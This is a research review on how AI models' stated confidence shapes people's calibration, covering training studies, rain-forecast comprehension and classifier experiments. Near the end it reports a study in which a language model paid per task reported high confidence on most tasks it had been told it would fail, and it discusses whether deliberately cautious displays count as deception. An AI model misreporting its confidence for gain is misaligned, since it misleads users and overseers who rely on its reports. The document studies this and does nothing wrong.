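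These results are compatible. The event planners saw no confidence figures, so they had nothing specific to align with, and two pieces of advice may be too few to change anyone's view of herself. Colombatto and colleagues add that the events were very different, so people may have judged each one by their existing beliefs about their abilities. If so, an assistant that changes a user's confidence about tax may not change her confidence about cooking. Still, this experiment had the advantage of a comparison group, and its null result is a good reason not to assume that every use of an AI changes people's self-confidence.

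Colombatto and colleagues also conclude that advice boosted self-confidence within each event, but their figures support a narrower claim. Advice made no difference to the later confidence ratings of people who started with average confidence. Later ratings followed earlier ones less closely with advice (a slope of 0.68) than without it (0.79). Advice therefore left unsure people somewhat surer, and confident people somewhat less sure, than they would otherwise have been.

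Getting good results with an AI can lead people to overrate their own ability even if the AI states no confidence. Koch describes two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, with 246 and 452 people, using logic problems like those in the American law school admission test. In the first, people using a language model scored about 3 points above a reference level but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. The weakest performers usually overestimate themselves most, but this pattern weakened or disappeared when people used the AI. Koch thinks people judged their ability by the quality of the work they produced with the AI. Bad advice may have a similar effect, since the research on AI advice and "I don't know" found that confidence can rise even when the available advice is wrong.

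### Correcting self-confidence directly

A designer could try to correct the user's confidence instead of adjusting the assistant's. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports three relevant studies. The first linked well-calibrated self-confidence to more appropriate reliance on an AI. The second compared a thinking exercise, rewards and feedback as ways to calibrate people's self-confidence, and the third added such calibration when people made decisions with an AI. Better-calibrated people relied on the AI more appropriately, but calibration did not eliminate overreliance.

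In *Beyond Awareness*, Cau and Spano (2025) tested whether the benefit of feedback lasts, again with income predictions. In their first study, 128 people answered 20 questions and learned after each one whether they were right. By the researchers' threshold, 116 were overconfident, 11 were well calibrated and one was underconfident. In their second study, 159 people went through the same exercise, learned which of these groups they belonged to, and answered 20 more questions. Those who continued without an AI did not become more accurate or better calibrated. Apparently, people who know they are overconfident still don't know which answers to doubt, or by how much.

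Some of the other participants gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise their own. They were more accurate and better calibrated than people without the AI. Cau and Spano attribute this to excessive alignment, because participants moved towards the AI's answers and confidence without examining the advice critically.

In Li and colleagues' experiment, alignment made most people's calibration worse, and the difference probably depends on whose answers people were judging. Someone will be well calibrated as long as she copies both the answers and the confidence of a calibrated AI. If she later answers alone but keeps the AI's confidence, she will be overconfident. Cau and Spano did not test participants again without the AI, so their experiment can't show how much of the AI's confidence people would have kept.

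Personality made some difference, though not to people's initial calibration. People who enjoy demanding thought had a higher opinion of their abilities but were no more accurate. Those who readily consider evidence against their own views made more accurate decisions in the second study and were less likely to reject good advice. An assistant's confidence may therefore affect some users much more than others, and an experiment's overall average would hide this difference.

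## What calibration training and rain forecasts have taught people

Psychologists were training people to be better calibrated long before AI assistants existed, and their results give a standard for judging what a hedging assistant might teach. In most of their studies, people say how sure they are of their own answers and later learn how well their confidence matched their accuracy. A user who reads an assistant's hedges may neither state her own confidence nor get that feedback. She is more like someone who has heard "a 30% chance of rain" on the radio for years, so it is also useful to compare her with the public that hears rain forecasts and look at what they have learned.

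### Feedback on many judgements

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 probability judgements, with detailed feedback after each session. People improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions showed the same pattern. About a third of participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before training.

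One round may have been enough because a 10-point gap between confidence and accuracy is clear over 200 answers, whereas chance can easily hide it over ten or twenty.

The training also seems to have lasted. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tested 15 of the trained people again three months to a year later, with 500 questions such as which of two cities has more people. They compared the trained group with 12 untrained people and eight people who knew the research on overconfidence, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves.

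| | Untrained | Trained earlier | Knew the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that were right | 68% | 68% | 75% |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | +5.7 points | −2.9 points | −6.8 points |
| Reliability term of the Brier score (lower is better) | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Answers given with complete certainty | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| Share of those that were right | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

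The trained people were the best calibrated, and they were nearly always right when they claimed to be certain. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers asked the trained group, but not the untrained group, to be as well calibrated as possible. In addition, a third of the people who had taken the training did not return for the test.

The last row shows what the training did not improve. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff divided the questions into an easy half and a hard half and calculated

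$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{easy}} - \bar r_{\text{hard}}}{P_{\text{easy}} - P_{\text{hard}}}$$

Here *r̄* is a person's average confidence and *P* is the share of answers she got right. A sensitivity of 1 means her confidence rises as much as her accuracy when the questions get easier, and 0 means it doesn't change. Across all three groups, people got 81% of the easy questions right and 58% of the hard ones. With a sensitivity of 0.30, a person's confidence would be only about 7 points higher on the easy questions than on the hard ones.

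The trained people had therefore learned to give lower figures, but they were no better than untrained people at noticing which questions were hard. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff concede that the trained group may have been lucky, since this test was about as hard as the ones the group had practised on. They estimate that trained people would be neither overconfident nor underconfident on a test where they got 63% of the answers right, compared with 78% for untrained people, so an easier test might have favoured the untrained group.

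The people who knew the research on overconfidence had overcorrected and become underconfident. Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, the final report on this research programme, calls their adjustment a "technical correction", meaning they had changed their numbers but not how they thought. That may be a little harsh, because they were twice as sensitive to difficulty as the trained group. But nobody had measured their sensitivity before they studied overconfidence, so studying it may not have caused the difference.

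### Courses and warnings

A shift towards lower confidence also explains much of what shorter training achieves. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested a commercial online course on 70 Canadian analysts. The course takes three to four hours, includes six practice tests with feedback, and teaches two techniques. In the first, a person who feels 80% sure of her answer imagines choosing between $1,000 if she is right and a spin of a wheel that pays $1,000 with an 80% chance. She lowers her confidence if she prefers the wheel and raises it if she prefers to bet on her answer, until she has no preference. In the second, she assumes her answer is wrong and thinks of reasons why.

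Before and after the course, the analysts judged 20 true-or-false statements about which of two cities was larger. They also gave, for each of 20 cities, a range they were 90% sure contained its population. At first, they were badly overconfident about the ranges, which were much too narrow, but underconfident about the true-or-false statements. After the course, their ranges were much better, but they were even more underconfident about the statements. Averaged over both tasks, the gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 33 points to 19, and all the improvement came from the ranges.

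Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly made people less sure, whether or not they needed to be. If it had improved their ability to monitor their own knowledge, their confidence should have risen where it was too low. Analysts who improved more on one task should also have tended to improve more on the other, but the correlation was close to zero. The study had no comparison group. Half of the analysts took the second test within about a day of finishing the course, so the study can't show whether the change lasted.

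Two minutes of reading can lower people's confidence. Friedman (2025) surveyed nearly 1,900 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners for *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*. The officials estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time.

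Before starting the survey, a random group of officials read that earlier participants had been overconfident, saw a graph of the errors, and learned that almost everyone would have scored better with less certainty. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who had not seen this material (lower is better). Friedman attributes 91% of the improvement to greater caution. But a person who answered 50% to every question would have scored 0.250, which is still better than the average for officials who had read the warning. Friedman measured the benefit in the same survey, and it may have faded by the next day.

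The older Perceptronics review concluded that simply warning people about overconfidence does not reduce it. Friedman gave officials a more specific warning by showing them how wrong their colleagues had been, and the survey was large enough to detect a small effect. An assistant that occasionally told its users how overconfident people like them tend to be might have a similar effect, at least for a few minutes. It would also make some people's judgments worse, as the course did with the analysts' true-or-false answers.

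### A year of forecasting

The best evidence that brief training can have a lasting effect comes from a forecasting tournament run by a research agency of the United States intelligence services. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 volunteers over three years. The volunteers gave a probability for each possible answer to questions such as who would win Taiwan's presidential election, and could revise their forecasts until the question closed.

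The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of training. The training warned about overconfidence and included a knowledge test with feedback on people's confidence. It also taught forecasting methods, such as checking how often similar events had happened.

| Group | Average confidence | Forecasts that were right | Overconfidence |
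|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Moore and colleagues report in their abstract that overconfidence was 3%, and that training and teamwork together reduced it to 1%. Their table gives a cleaner comparison, with overconfidence of 4.3 points for untrained people working alone and 0.7 for trained teams. Training helped mostly by lowering confidence, and teamwork mostly by raising accuracy. Neither benefit faded over the roughly nine-month forecasting year.

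These volunteers were unusually well placed to learn. A quarter had doctorates, and most spent several hours a week on their forecasts. All of them, trained or not, gave numerical forecasts and received regular Brier scores, which may be why even the untrained group was only slightly overconfident. Moore and colleagues cite average overconfidence of 9 points in earlier research. Calibration improved from the start of a forecasting year to its end, but volunteers with two or three years of experience were no better calibrated than those with one. Volunteers were also still overconfident when they claimed complete certainty. Those forecasts came true 84% of the time, compared with 90% for forecasts made with 95% confidence.

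### Feedback that did not help

Feedback does not always improve calibration, even when it is frequent and precise. *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) reports experiments with 610 and 871 people, who chose the larger of two cities and said how confident they were. One group received no feedback. A second learned after each question whether they were right and, after each block of questions, how many they had got right. A third also received a score for each answer and a report after each block on whether they were overconfident or underconfident overall. Neither kind of feedback improved calibration.

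The score came from the Practical scoring rule, which Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, designed to be easy to understand. It is a modified version of the logarithmic rule, which scores people by

$$S = \ln p$$

where *p* is the probability a person gave to the answer that turned out to be right. In a choice between two cities, someone who is 90% sure scores −0.11 if she is right and −2.30 if she is wrong. At 60%, the scores are −0.51 and −0.92. Confident errors are therefore very costly, and over many questions a person scores best by reporting her confidence honestly.

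It is not clear why this feedback failed when other feedback had worked. Scores for single answers may be hard to learn from, because a person who is right to be 80% sure will still be wrong one time in five. But Martin and Mandel also told people about their overall bias. *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992) found that feedback about calibration helped people who made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Martin and Mandel suggest that successful training usually involves intensive sessions with experienced trainers. Their experiments were much larger than those of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff or of Kelly and Mandel, and are good evidence that showing people scores on a screen is not enough to improve their calibration.

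People can also receive accurate feedback for years and remain overconfident. *Accurate feedback doesn't necessarily dent people's overconfidence* (Workplace Insight) reports this from research on 3,388 competitive chess players in 22 countries, whose official ratings are continually updated with their results. Players can see from their ratings how strong they are, but they don't have to state their chance of winning before each game, so they have no record of their confidence to compare with the results.

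### Whether training carries over to new subjects

Someone who learns caution about general-knowledge questions may not apply it to her own field. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Kelly and Mandel found no link between improvements on their two tasks, although both were about city populations.

Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019) tested whether calibration training in one subject carries over to another in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, a study of 54 current and recent students of petroleum engineering. The students first answered general-knowledge questions by giving ranges that they were 80% sure contained the right answer. Then 25 of them received a personal report on their overconfidence, with advice to give wider ranges. The share of their ranges that contained the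 answer rose from 42% to 59% on a second general-knowledge test, still well short of 80%. On questions about petroleum engineering, the share was 50%, about the same as for the 29 students who had received no report.

The trained group showed no transfer compared with the other students, but they kept about half of their improvement over their own first test. Babadimas and colleagues can't tell which reading is correct, but they conclude that any transfer was far from complete, perhaps because students did not recognize that the same lesson applied. Earlier study could also have hidden a benefit, since 72% of the students without a report had previously studied calibration, compared with 40% of those who received one.

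A study with a forecasting app was somewhat more encouraging. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2024) had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of the app's training took less than half an hour and modestly improved calibration and accuracy and reduced overconfidence. The researchers call the study exploratory and estimated the benefit by comparing students who were similar in other respects. Unlike the engineering students, these students were tested over several weeks on events that had not yet happened.

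The tournament provides stronger evidence of transfer, because an hour of general training improved forecasts on hundreds of political questions. But the training also taught forecasting methods, so better calibration may have come partly from better forecasting. Babadimas and colleagues cite older work in which people who practised on several different tasks transferred more of what they had learned. An assistant covers many subjects, so it might aid transfer in the same way if it taught calibration at all.

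### What the public learned from rain forecasts

Americans have heard rain forecasts as probabilities since 1965, when, according to *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984), the US National Weather Service began to publish them routinely across the country. A forecast of "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means that it will rain on about three in ten days with conditions like tomorrow's, not that it will rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the region.

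Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in five cities to choose among these three meanings.

| City | Rain probabilities in the mass media by 2002 | Chose the standard meaning |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Since 1965 | About two thirds |
| Amsterdam | Since 1975 | Between a fifth and a third |
| Berlin | Since the late 1980s | Between a fifth and a third |
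| Milan | Only on the internet | Between a fifth and a third |
| Athens | None | Between a fifth and a third |

In all four European cities, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time. Some people gave their own explanations. Several in New York and Berlin thought that three in ten meteorologists expected rain, and a woman in Berlin said that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black.

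New York's result alone doesn't establish that people learn what the forecasts mean by hearing them for long enough. New York also differs from the European cities in its language, schools and media, any of which might explain the result, and nobody had asked New Yorkers the same question before 1965. Across the other cities, understanding did not rise steadily with exposure, even though Amsterdam had had the forecasts for 27 years and Athens had never had them.

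Gigerenzer and colleagues calculated the share of each person's life in which forecasts had included rain probabilities. People with more exposure chose the standard meaning more often, but the correlation was only 0.2, so exposure accounted for about 4% of the variation in answers. Even this may overstate the effect of exposure. Everyone in Milan and Athens had an exposure of zero, so part of the correlation reflects the difference between New York and the other cities. Among people who lived through the introduction of the forecasts, younger people also had more exposure than older people and may have understood the question better for other reasons.

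A later British survey supports that suspicion. In *Do location-specific forecasts pose a new challenge for communicating uncertainty?*, Abraham, Bartlett and colleagues (2015) questioned 274 people in and around Reading, and 27% chose the standard meaning. People under 40 and people with degrees did better. Those who preferred phone apps and websites, which were increasingly showing rain probabilities, did not do significantly better than those who preferred television, radio or newspapers.

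Many Americans also misunderstand rain forecasts despite long exposure to them. A University of Washington news release describes three experiments by Susan Joslyn and colleagues with more than 450 students in the Pacific Northwest, who had probably heard rain probabilities all their lives. In the first, only 43% recognized that the forecast did not indicate how long it would rain or over what area. In the third, 52% did, and students made fewer mistakes when the forecast also gave the chance of no rain.

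### Misunderstanding the event or the probability

Most of these people understood that "30%" was a probability but not which event it described. In 1980, Allan Murphy and colleagues asked 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, most of them students, what such a forecast meant. According to Gigerenzer and colleagues, 39% correctly said that it gave the chance of rain at any particular point in the area, while 56% thought it was the chance of rain somewhere in the area. Both answers treat 30% as a probability. Most people in the five-city survey could likewise restate the figure correctly, for example as odds of seven to three against rain.

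The same confusion can arise with any probability. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients they had a 30% to 50% chance of a sexual problem if they took Prozac. The psychiatrist meant that three to five in every ten people taking it would have a problem, but many patients thought something would go wrong in 30% to 50% of their own sexual encounters. Similarly, when an assistant says it is "80% sure" after four paragraphs of advice, a user may not know whether the figure covers its main conclusion or everything it has written.

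The surveys may also make the public look more confused than it is. *Communicating Probability Forecasts* (Mylne, 2023), a review for Britain's Met Office, cites research by Marie Juanchich and Miroslav Sirota, who argue that "30% of days like tomorrow" words the right answer awkwardly. When they instead offered the answer that 30% of simulations predict rain in the area, the vast majority of people got it right. Many people in Reading rejected all three standard meanings and restated the forecast in their own words, which may show some understanding.

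These surveys show that people can hear rain probabilities for decades and still be unsure what the numbers refer to. None of them measured whether people who grew up with the forecasts are better at judging their own confidence, or whether hearing the forecasts changed how they judge anything else.

### Why forecasters learned more than listeners

Weather forecasters are among the best-calibrated people psychologists have studied. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World*, ran experiments in four National Weather Service offices, including one in which forecasters gave temperature ranges. Moore and colleagues cite later work by Murphy and Winkler in which meteorologists' next-day rain forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.13. The tournament volunteers scored 0.14 in the last week of each question. The comparison is rough because Brier scores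 also depend on how predictable the events are, and many political questions are easy to answer just before they close.

A forecaster states a probability of rain, sees the next day whether it rained, and then makes another forecast of the same kind. If she makes one forecast every working day, she sees more than 200 results a year, about as many as the judgements Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants made before the feedback they learned most from. Kelly and Mandel note that racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players also get timely feedback and are very well calibrated.

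A listener sees the same rain as the forecaster but has made no forecast. If she kept count, she could learn whether it rains on 30% of the days when the radio says "30%", but she would be measuring the forecaster's calibration. To measure her own, she would have to write down a probability before hearing each forecast and compare it with the weather. A user could do the same with an assistant, although she would find out the right answer far less often than someone checking for rain.

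### Better decisions without full understanding

People can still benefit from a probability even if they cannot explain it. Mylne draws heavily on a 2022 review by Joseph Ripberger and colleagues, who identified 327 relevant studies. Nearly all of those that compared probabilities with plain forecasts found that people given probabilities made better decisions, trusted the information more or understood it better. A study counted as favourable even if it found only one of these benefits, so the total does not show how often decisions improved. The Met Office also had a practical interest in whether probabilities help, because it was moving to a forecasting system that produces them.

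The surveys suggest that misreading a forecast often does little harm. Only 27% of the people in Reading chose the standard meaning, but Abraham and colleagues found that they generally made sensible decisions when they saw forecasts with different chances of rain. In the five cities, people who understood the forecast said on average that they would take an umbrella at a 56% chance of rain. The average was 54% for those who thought the percentage referred to time and 51% for those who thought it referred to area.

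Joslyn's students who misread the forecast were more likely to plan on a hooded jacket or an umbrella, apparently because they thought rain was certain and only its duration or location was in doubt. A town that closed its schools or sent out snowploughs because of the same mistake would waste a good deal of money. Ripberger and colleagues recommend putting a number beside any verbal hedge, as in "severe thunderstorms are possible (20% chance) this evening", because people read the words differently depending on the danger. By one estimate they cite, someone who takes "a slight chance" of showers to mean 1% to 5% will take "a slight chance" of a hurricane to mean 10% to 15%.

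## Whether watching an AI's probabilities teaches calibration

In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, published in November 2026, Phillip Hegeman, Eeshan Hasan and colleagues asked participants to give a probability for an image before seeing the AI's prediction for the same image. Participants repeated this a hundred times, then judged new images without the AI.

### One AI with three displays

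The 300 participants were American novices. They first looked at 40 labelled photographs of white blood cells, half of them showing blasts, which are immature cells that indicate cancer when there are too many. In the first stage of the experiment, participants entered the probability that each of 100 cells was a blast and saw the right answer each time. In the second, they judged another 100 cells and saw the AI's prediction after each one instead of the right answer. In the third, they judged 180 images without the AI or feedback. They could win a $4 bonus for this last stage, and the chance of winning was one minus their Brier score, so reporting honest probabilities gave them the best chance. Half of the participants finished within 48 minutes.

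The AI was an image classifier that was right about 94% of the time, and the researchers told all the participants this. Three groups of 100 people each saw its predictions in a different form. The first group saw the classifier's original probabilities. These were too cautious for its accuracy because it had been trained to predict an adjusted average of skilled annotators' probabilities, so its probabilities were about as uncertain as a person's. For the second group, the researchers corrected the probabilities to match the classifier's accuracy, and more than 80% of the corrected values were either 10% or below or 90% or above. The third group saw only "Blast" or "Non-blast". The AI classified each cell the same way for all three groups.

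| What people saw | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Cells classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious probabilities | 0.063 → 0.041 | 0.058 → 0.068 | 70% → 74% |
| Calibrated probabilities | 0.062 → 0.068 | 0.059 → 0.061 | 69% → 72% |
| Categories only | 0.067 → 0.067 | 0.047 → 0.052 | 67% → 70% |

The table compares the first stage with the unaided test and leaves out repeated images. Only the people who saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their reliability improved by 0.021 more than it did for people who saw categories (95% interval 0.008 to 0.034) and by 0.026 more than for people who saw calibrated probabilities (0.013 to 0.039). All three groups became slightly more accurate, by similar amounts.

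Adding the uncertainty term of 0.25 to these figures gives rough Brier scores. In the first stage, all three groups scored between 0.25 and 0.27, no better than if they had answered 50% every time. Overconfidence had cancelled the benefit of classifying about 70% of the cells correctly. In the unaided test, the people who had seen the cautious probabilities scored about 0.22, while the other two groups still scored about 0.26. These scores correspond to a 78% chance of winning the bonus for the first group and 74% for the other two.

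Every group used some form of the AI in the second stage, so the experiment can't show how people would have done if they had practised alone, or whether the calibrated probabilities held anyone back.

### Measuring over-extremity

The researchers measured over-extremity with a line that relates the probabilities people state to how often the cells turn out to be blasts:

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \alpha\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta$$

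Here *p* is the probability a person states, and *q* is the share of cells assigned that probability that are blasts. The slope *α* is 1 when the person's probabilities are as extreme as they should be, below 1 when they are too extreme, and 0 when they are unrelated to whether the cells are blasts. The term *β* measures any general tendency to say "blast" too often or too rarely. It was small, so the calculations below leave it out.

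Before they saw the AI, people in the cautious group had an average slope of 0.29, which means they were right about 70% of the time when they said 95%. The log odds of 95% are 2.94, and 0.29 × 2.94 = 0.85, which is the log odds of 70%. In the unaided test their slope was 0.55, which by the same calculation means they were right about 83% of the time when they said 95%.

| Stated probability | Share that were blasts, before the AI | Share that were blasts, unaided test |
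|---|---|---|
| 60% | 53% | 56% |
| 75% | 58% | 65% |
| 90% | 65% | 77% |
| 95% | 70% | 83% |
| 99% | 79% | 93% |

They were still overconfident, but much less so. The average slope stayed at 0.28 among people who saw the calibrated probabilities and rose only from 0.29 to 0.33 among those who saw categories.

In the cautious group, the slope rose by an average of 0.26, but the rise varied a good deal from person to person. Using their model, the researchers estimated its standard deviation at about 0.26 as well. If the rises follow a normal curve, as the researchers assumed, roughly one person in six did not become less over-extreme.

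### Whether people learned which cells are hard

A person's slope can rise because she has learned to be less sure in general and moves all her probabilities towards 50%. It can also rise because she has learned which cells are hard, and says 60% for those while keeping 95% for the easy ones.

To separate the two, Hegeman and colleagues first removed any general shift. They replaced each probability a person stated with the share of cells that were blasts when she stated it. Suppose 70% of the cells she rated at 95% at the start were blasts, and she later rates the same cells at 83%. If 70% of them are still blasts, both figures become 70%, which removes the effect of her greater caution. But if she has learned to tell those cells apart, she might now give some of them a probability that corresponds to 85% and others one that corresponds to 55%, so her corrected probabilities would be more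 spread out than before.

Resolution measures this spread with a single number, which can hide differences that matter for decisions. Imagine two perfectly calibrated judges. Anna is certain about a third of the cells, and right, but says 50% for the rest. Ben says 21% for half of the cells and 79% for the other half. Both have a resolution of 0.083. A doctor who treats whenever the chance of cancer exceeds some threshold *t* would gain, on average,

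$$V_t = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\max(a_b - t,\ 0)$$

where *a<sub>b</sub>* is the share of blasts among the cells given one particular probability and *n<sub>b</sub>*/*N* is the proportion of cells that received it. If treatment is mild and worth giving above 25%, Anna's judgements are worth 0.29 and Ben's 0.27. If it is worth giving only above 50%, Anna's are worth 0.08 and Ben's 0.14. Neither judge is better for every doctor. By a criterion that David Blackwell published in 1951, one set of judgements is more informative than another only if it is worth at least as much at every threshold.

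By this test, people's judgements became very slightly more informative in all three groups. The improvement was no larger for those who saw probabilities than for those who saw only categories. People in the cautious group adopted much of the AI's general caution without learning which cells to be cautious about.

The evidence for that last point is weaker than the evidence that calibration improved. The researchers had not planned the comparison, and they made it by looking at a graph, without a statistical test. Resolution rose more in the cautious group than in the other two, by 0.006 and 0.008. Those differences could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with differences of 0.014 and 0.017, which would be a useful gain for people who started at 0.058. Some learning about individual cells may therefore have gone undetected.

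Hegeman and colleagues connect the general shift with confidence alignment. However, people who saw the calibrated probabilities did not become more extreme, although those probabilities were far more extreme than their own and alignment alone would predict such a change. They may have seen no reason to copy the certainty of an AI that was right 94% of the time, because the first stage had shown them that they themselves were wrong about three times in ten. A cautious figure from such an accurate AI may also have been a strong hint that the cells were difficult. The experiment did not test either explanation.

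### A more accurate model shows less doubt

The white-blood-cell classifier is right 94% of the time, so to be well calibrated it should be 94% confident on average. A novice who classifies 74% of the cells correctly should average 74%. If the classifier's accuracy improves to 99%, its average confidence should rise to 99%, but the novice's should stay at 74% until she gets better at the task. A perfect classifier would show only 0% and 100%. That would amount to outcome feedback, which has a poor record of teaching calibration.

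So the figure that best describes a model may not be the one that most helps a learner, and the gap between them grows as models improve. This would matter less if people learned which cases are hard, since even a very confident model is less sure about some cases than others. But if they mostly pick up a general level of confidence, an excellent model's accurate probabilities are a poor guide to how confident a novice should be.

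The display that best helps people make an immediate decision may differ from the one that best teaches calibration. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, gave people yes-or-no questions about paintings, city photographs, sarcasm and incomes, followed by advice that was right about 80% of the time. The advice was presented as an AI's but was the average answer of earlier participants. People were right 64% to 73% of the time before they saw it, yet they changed their response in only about half of cases. The researchers then modelled this behaviour to work out how much to exaggerate the advice's confidence. People who saw the exaggerated figures gave better final answers.

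That result conflicts with Li and colleagues' experiment on city photographs, in which an overconfident AI helped people less than a calibrated one. Exaggeration probably helps when people would otherwise ignore an adviser that knows more than they do, and hurts when they already follow it too readily. The same AI might have to understate its confidence to train a novice but overstate it to get her to take good advice. In *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025) model a similar choice mathematically. Their algorithm decides what information to show a person, and can either make the most of what she knows now or give her chances to learn, which may take longer but lead to better decisions later.

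### Whether an assistant may show more doubt than it has

Hegeman and colleagues write that their result does not justify secretly misreporting a model's uncertainty. They want the calibrated probability to remain available and any altered version to be openly labelled, made for a stated purpose and subject to oversight. Their experiment did not test such a display. Participants knew that the AI was 94% accurate, but the instructions described its figures only as predictions and did not mention that they were too low.

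The most obvious objection is that an assistant that says "70%" when it should say "95%" misleads the user, even if it does so for her benefit. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its assistant to behave, says Claude should avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has" and should not tell even white lies. This is partly because Claude talks with so many people that a seemingly harmless deception in one conversation could damage trust in all the others. But the document applies these rules only to sincere claims. If a user asks for a practice mode knowing that its figures are deliberately cautious, both sides understand that the figures are not Claude's own estimates, and giving them would be no more dishonest than writing a persuasive essay on request.

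For the white blood cells, a more accurate label might have removed the problem. The classifier's original output was an estimate of what skilled annotators would say about a cell. "Skilled people would put this at about 72%" could be true, while "there is a 72% chance that this is a blast" understates how well the classifier can identify blasts. Nobody has tested whether people would learn as much from the first wording. They might learn more, because they may find other people's doubt more relevant to their own than a machine's uncertainty.

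A display can alter probabilities without losing information if the user knows the rule. For example, if it halves the log odds of every probability, 95% appears as 81% and 99% as 91%, and the user can recover the original figures by doubling the log odds. The danger is letting the AI or its maker decide case by case how confident to sound. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, studied an AI that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, whether or not it succeeds. They told a language model its true chance of success on each task and let it choose what confidence to report. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail.

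They calculate that this reporting wiped out 68% of what users stood to gain from handing over tasks. Even a user who understood exactly what the AI was doing could not recover most of the loss, because the AI now gave the same report for good and bad prospects. The game also gives the AI a motive for false modesty. If it expects to fail, it can report low confidence so that the user does the task herself and never sees it fail. A company allowed to add caution for educational reasons could use it to protect its product's reputation, and users would struggle to tell the difference.

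Open disclosure might stop the display from working. A user who knows that "81%" means 95% may translate it back and again see a very confident AI. Li and Steyvers found that people learn this kind of translation within 50 answers if they see every result. The participants who judged white blood cells saw no results while they had the AI, so they had little chance to learn it.

Disclosure can also make people trust a system less than they should, as Li and colleagues' warnings did. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025) studied the displays that vehicles use to signal to other road users. People who knew that a display might deceive them for their own good also trusted it less, whether or not it actually deceived them.

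A cautious display also makes people less likely to take the AI's suggestions while they are using it. In Li and colleagues' first experiment, participants took 40% of the suggestions from an underconfident AI and 57% from an equally accurate, calibrated one. That may be acceptable in a training exercise, where a wrong answer harms nobody, but not when someone is asking about the dose of a medicine. Hegeman and colleagues suggest matching the display's caution to each learner's current ability.

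The case for deliberate caution is therefore reasonable for a training tool that people have chosen to use and that lets them see the true figure with one click. It is much weaker for a general assistant, which must help with immediate decisions and seldom has information about how skilled its user is.

### Learning from an AI's reading of lung scans

People who saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated than the other groups but hardly any more accurate. Two field experiments with lung scans had rather different results. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports on 576 medical trainees at a large teaching hospital in China, all new to reading scans. After a one-hour lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases, the trainees decided whether the growths in 30 chest scans were cancerous and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. The AI classified 25 of the 30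 scans correctly.

In the first study, 336 trainees had the AI's help during the workshop, during the 30 scans, during both, or not at all. In the workshop, the AI drew an outline around the growth and gave the probability of cancer and seven measurements, such as volume and location.

The second study, with 240 trainees, tested two other arrangements. One group had the AI for only the first 15 scans. Another group saw a reduced version of the AI in the workshop, with only the outline and the probability, and had no AI afterwards. The results cover the last 15 scans, which everyone read without AI.

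| When people had the AI | AI present at the test | Accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy | Accuracy of three-person votes | Same votes if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First study* | | | | | |
| Never | No | 67.8% | 13.6 points | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| Workshop | No | 71.0% | 10.2 points | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| All 30 scans | Yes | 75.5% | 7.6 points | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Workshop and all 30 scans | Yes | 81.3% | 6.2 points | 88.8% | 90.8% |
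| *Second study* | | | | | |
| Never | No | 77.8% | 9.3 points | 82.1% | 87.4% |
| First 15 scans | No | 87.7% | 6.6 points | 93.2% | 95.8% |
| Workshop, reduced version | No | 82.4% | 9.6 points | 86.1% | 91.9% |

Trainees who had the AI only in the workshop were later about 3 points more accurate without it, and better calibrated, than those who had never had it. The trainees who had it for the first 15 scans improved more, by about 10 points. They rejected 76% of its wrong verdicts but only 14% of its right ones, so they had not simply copied it.

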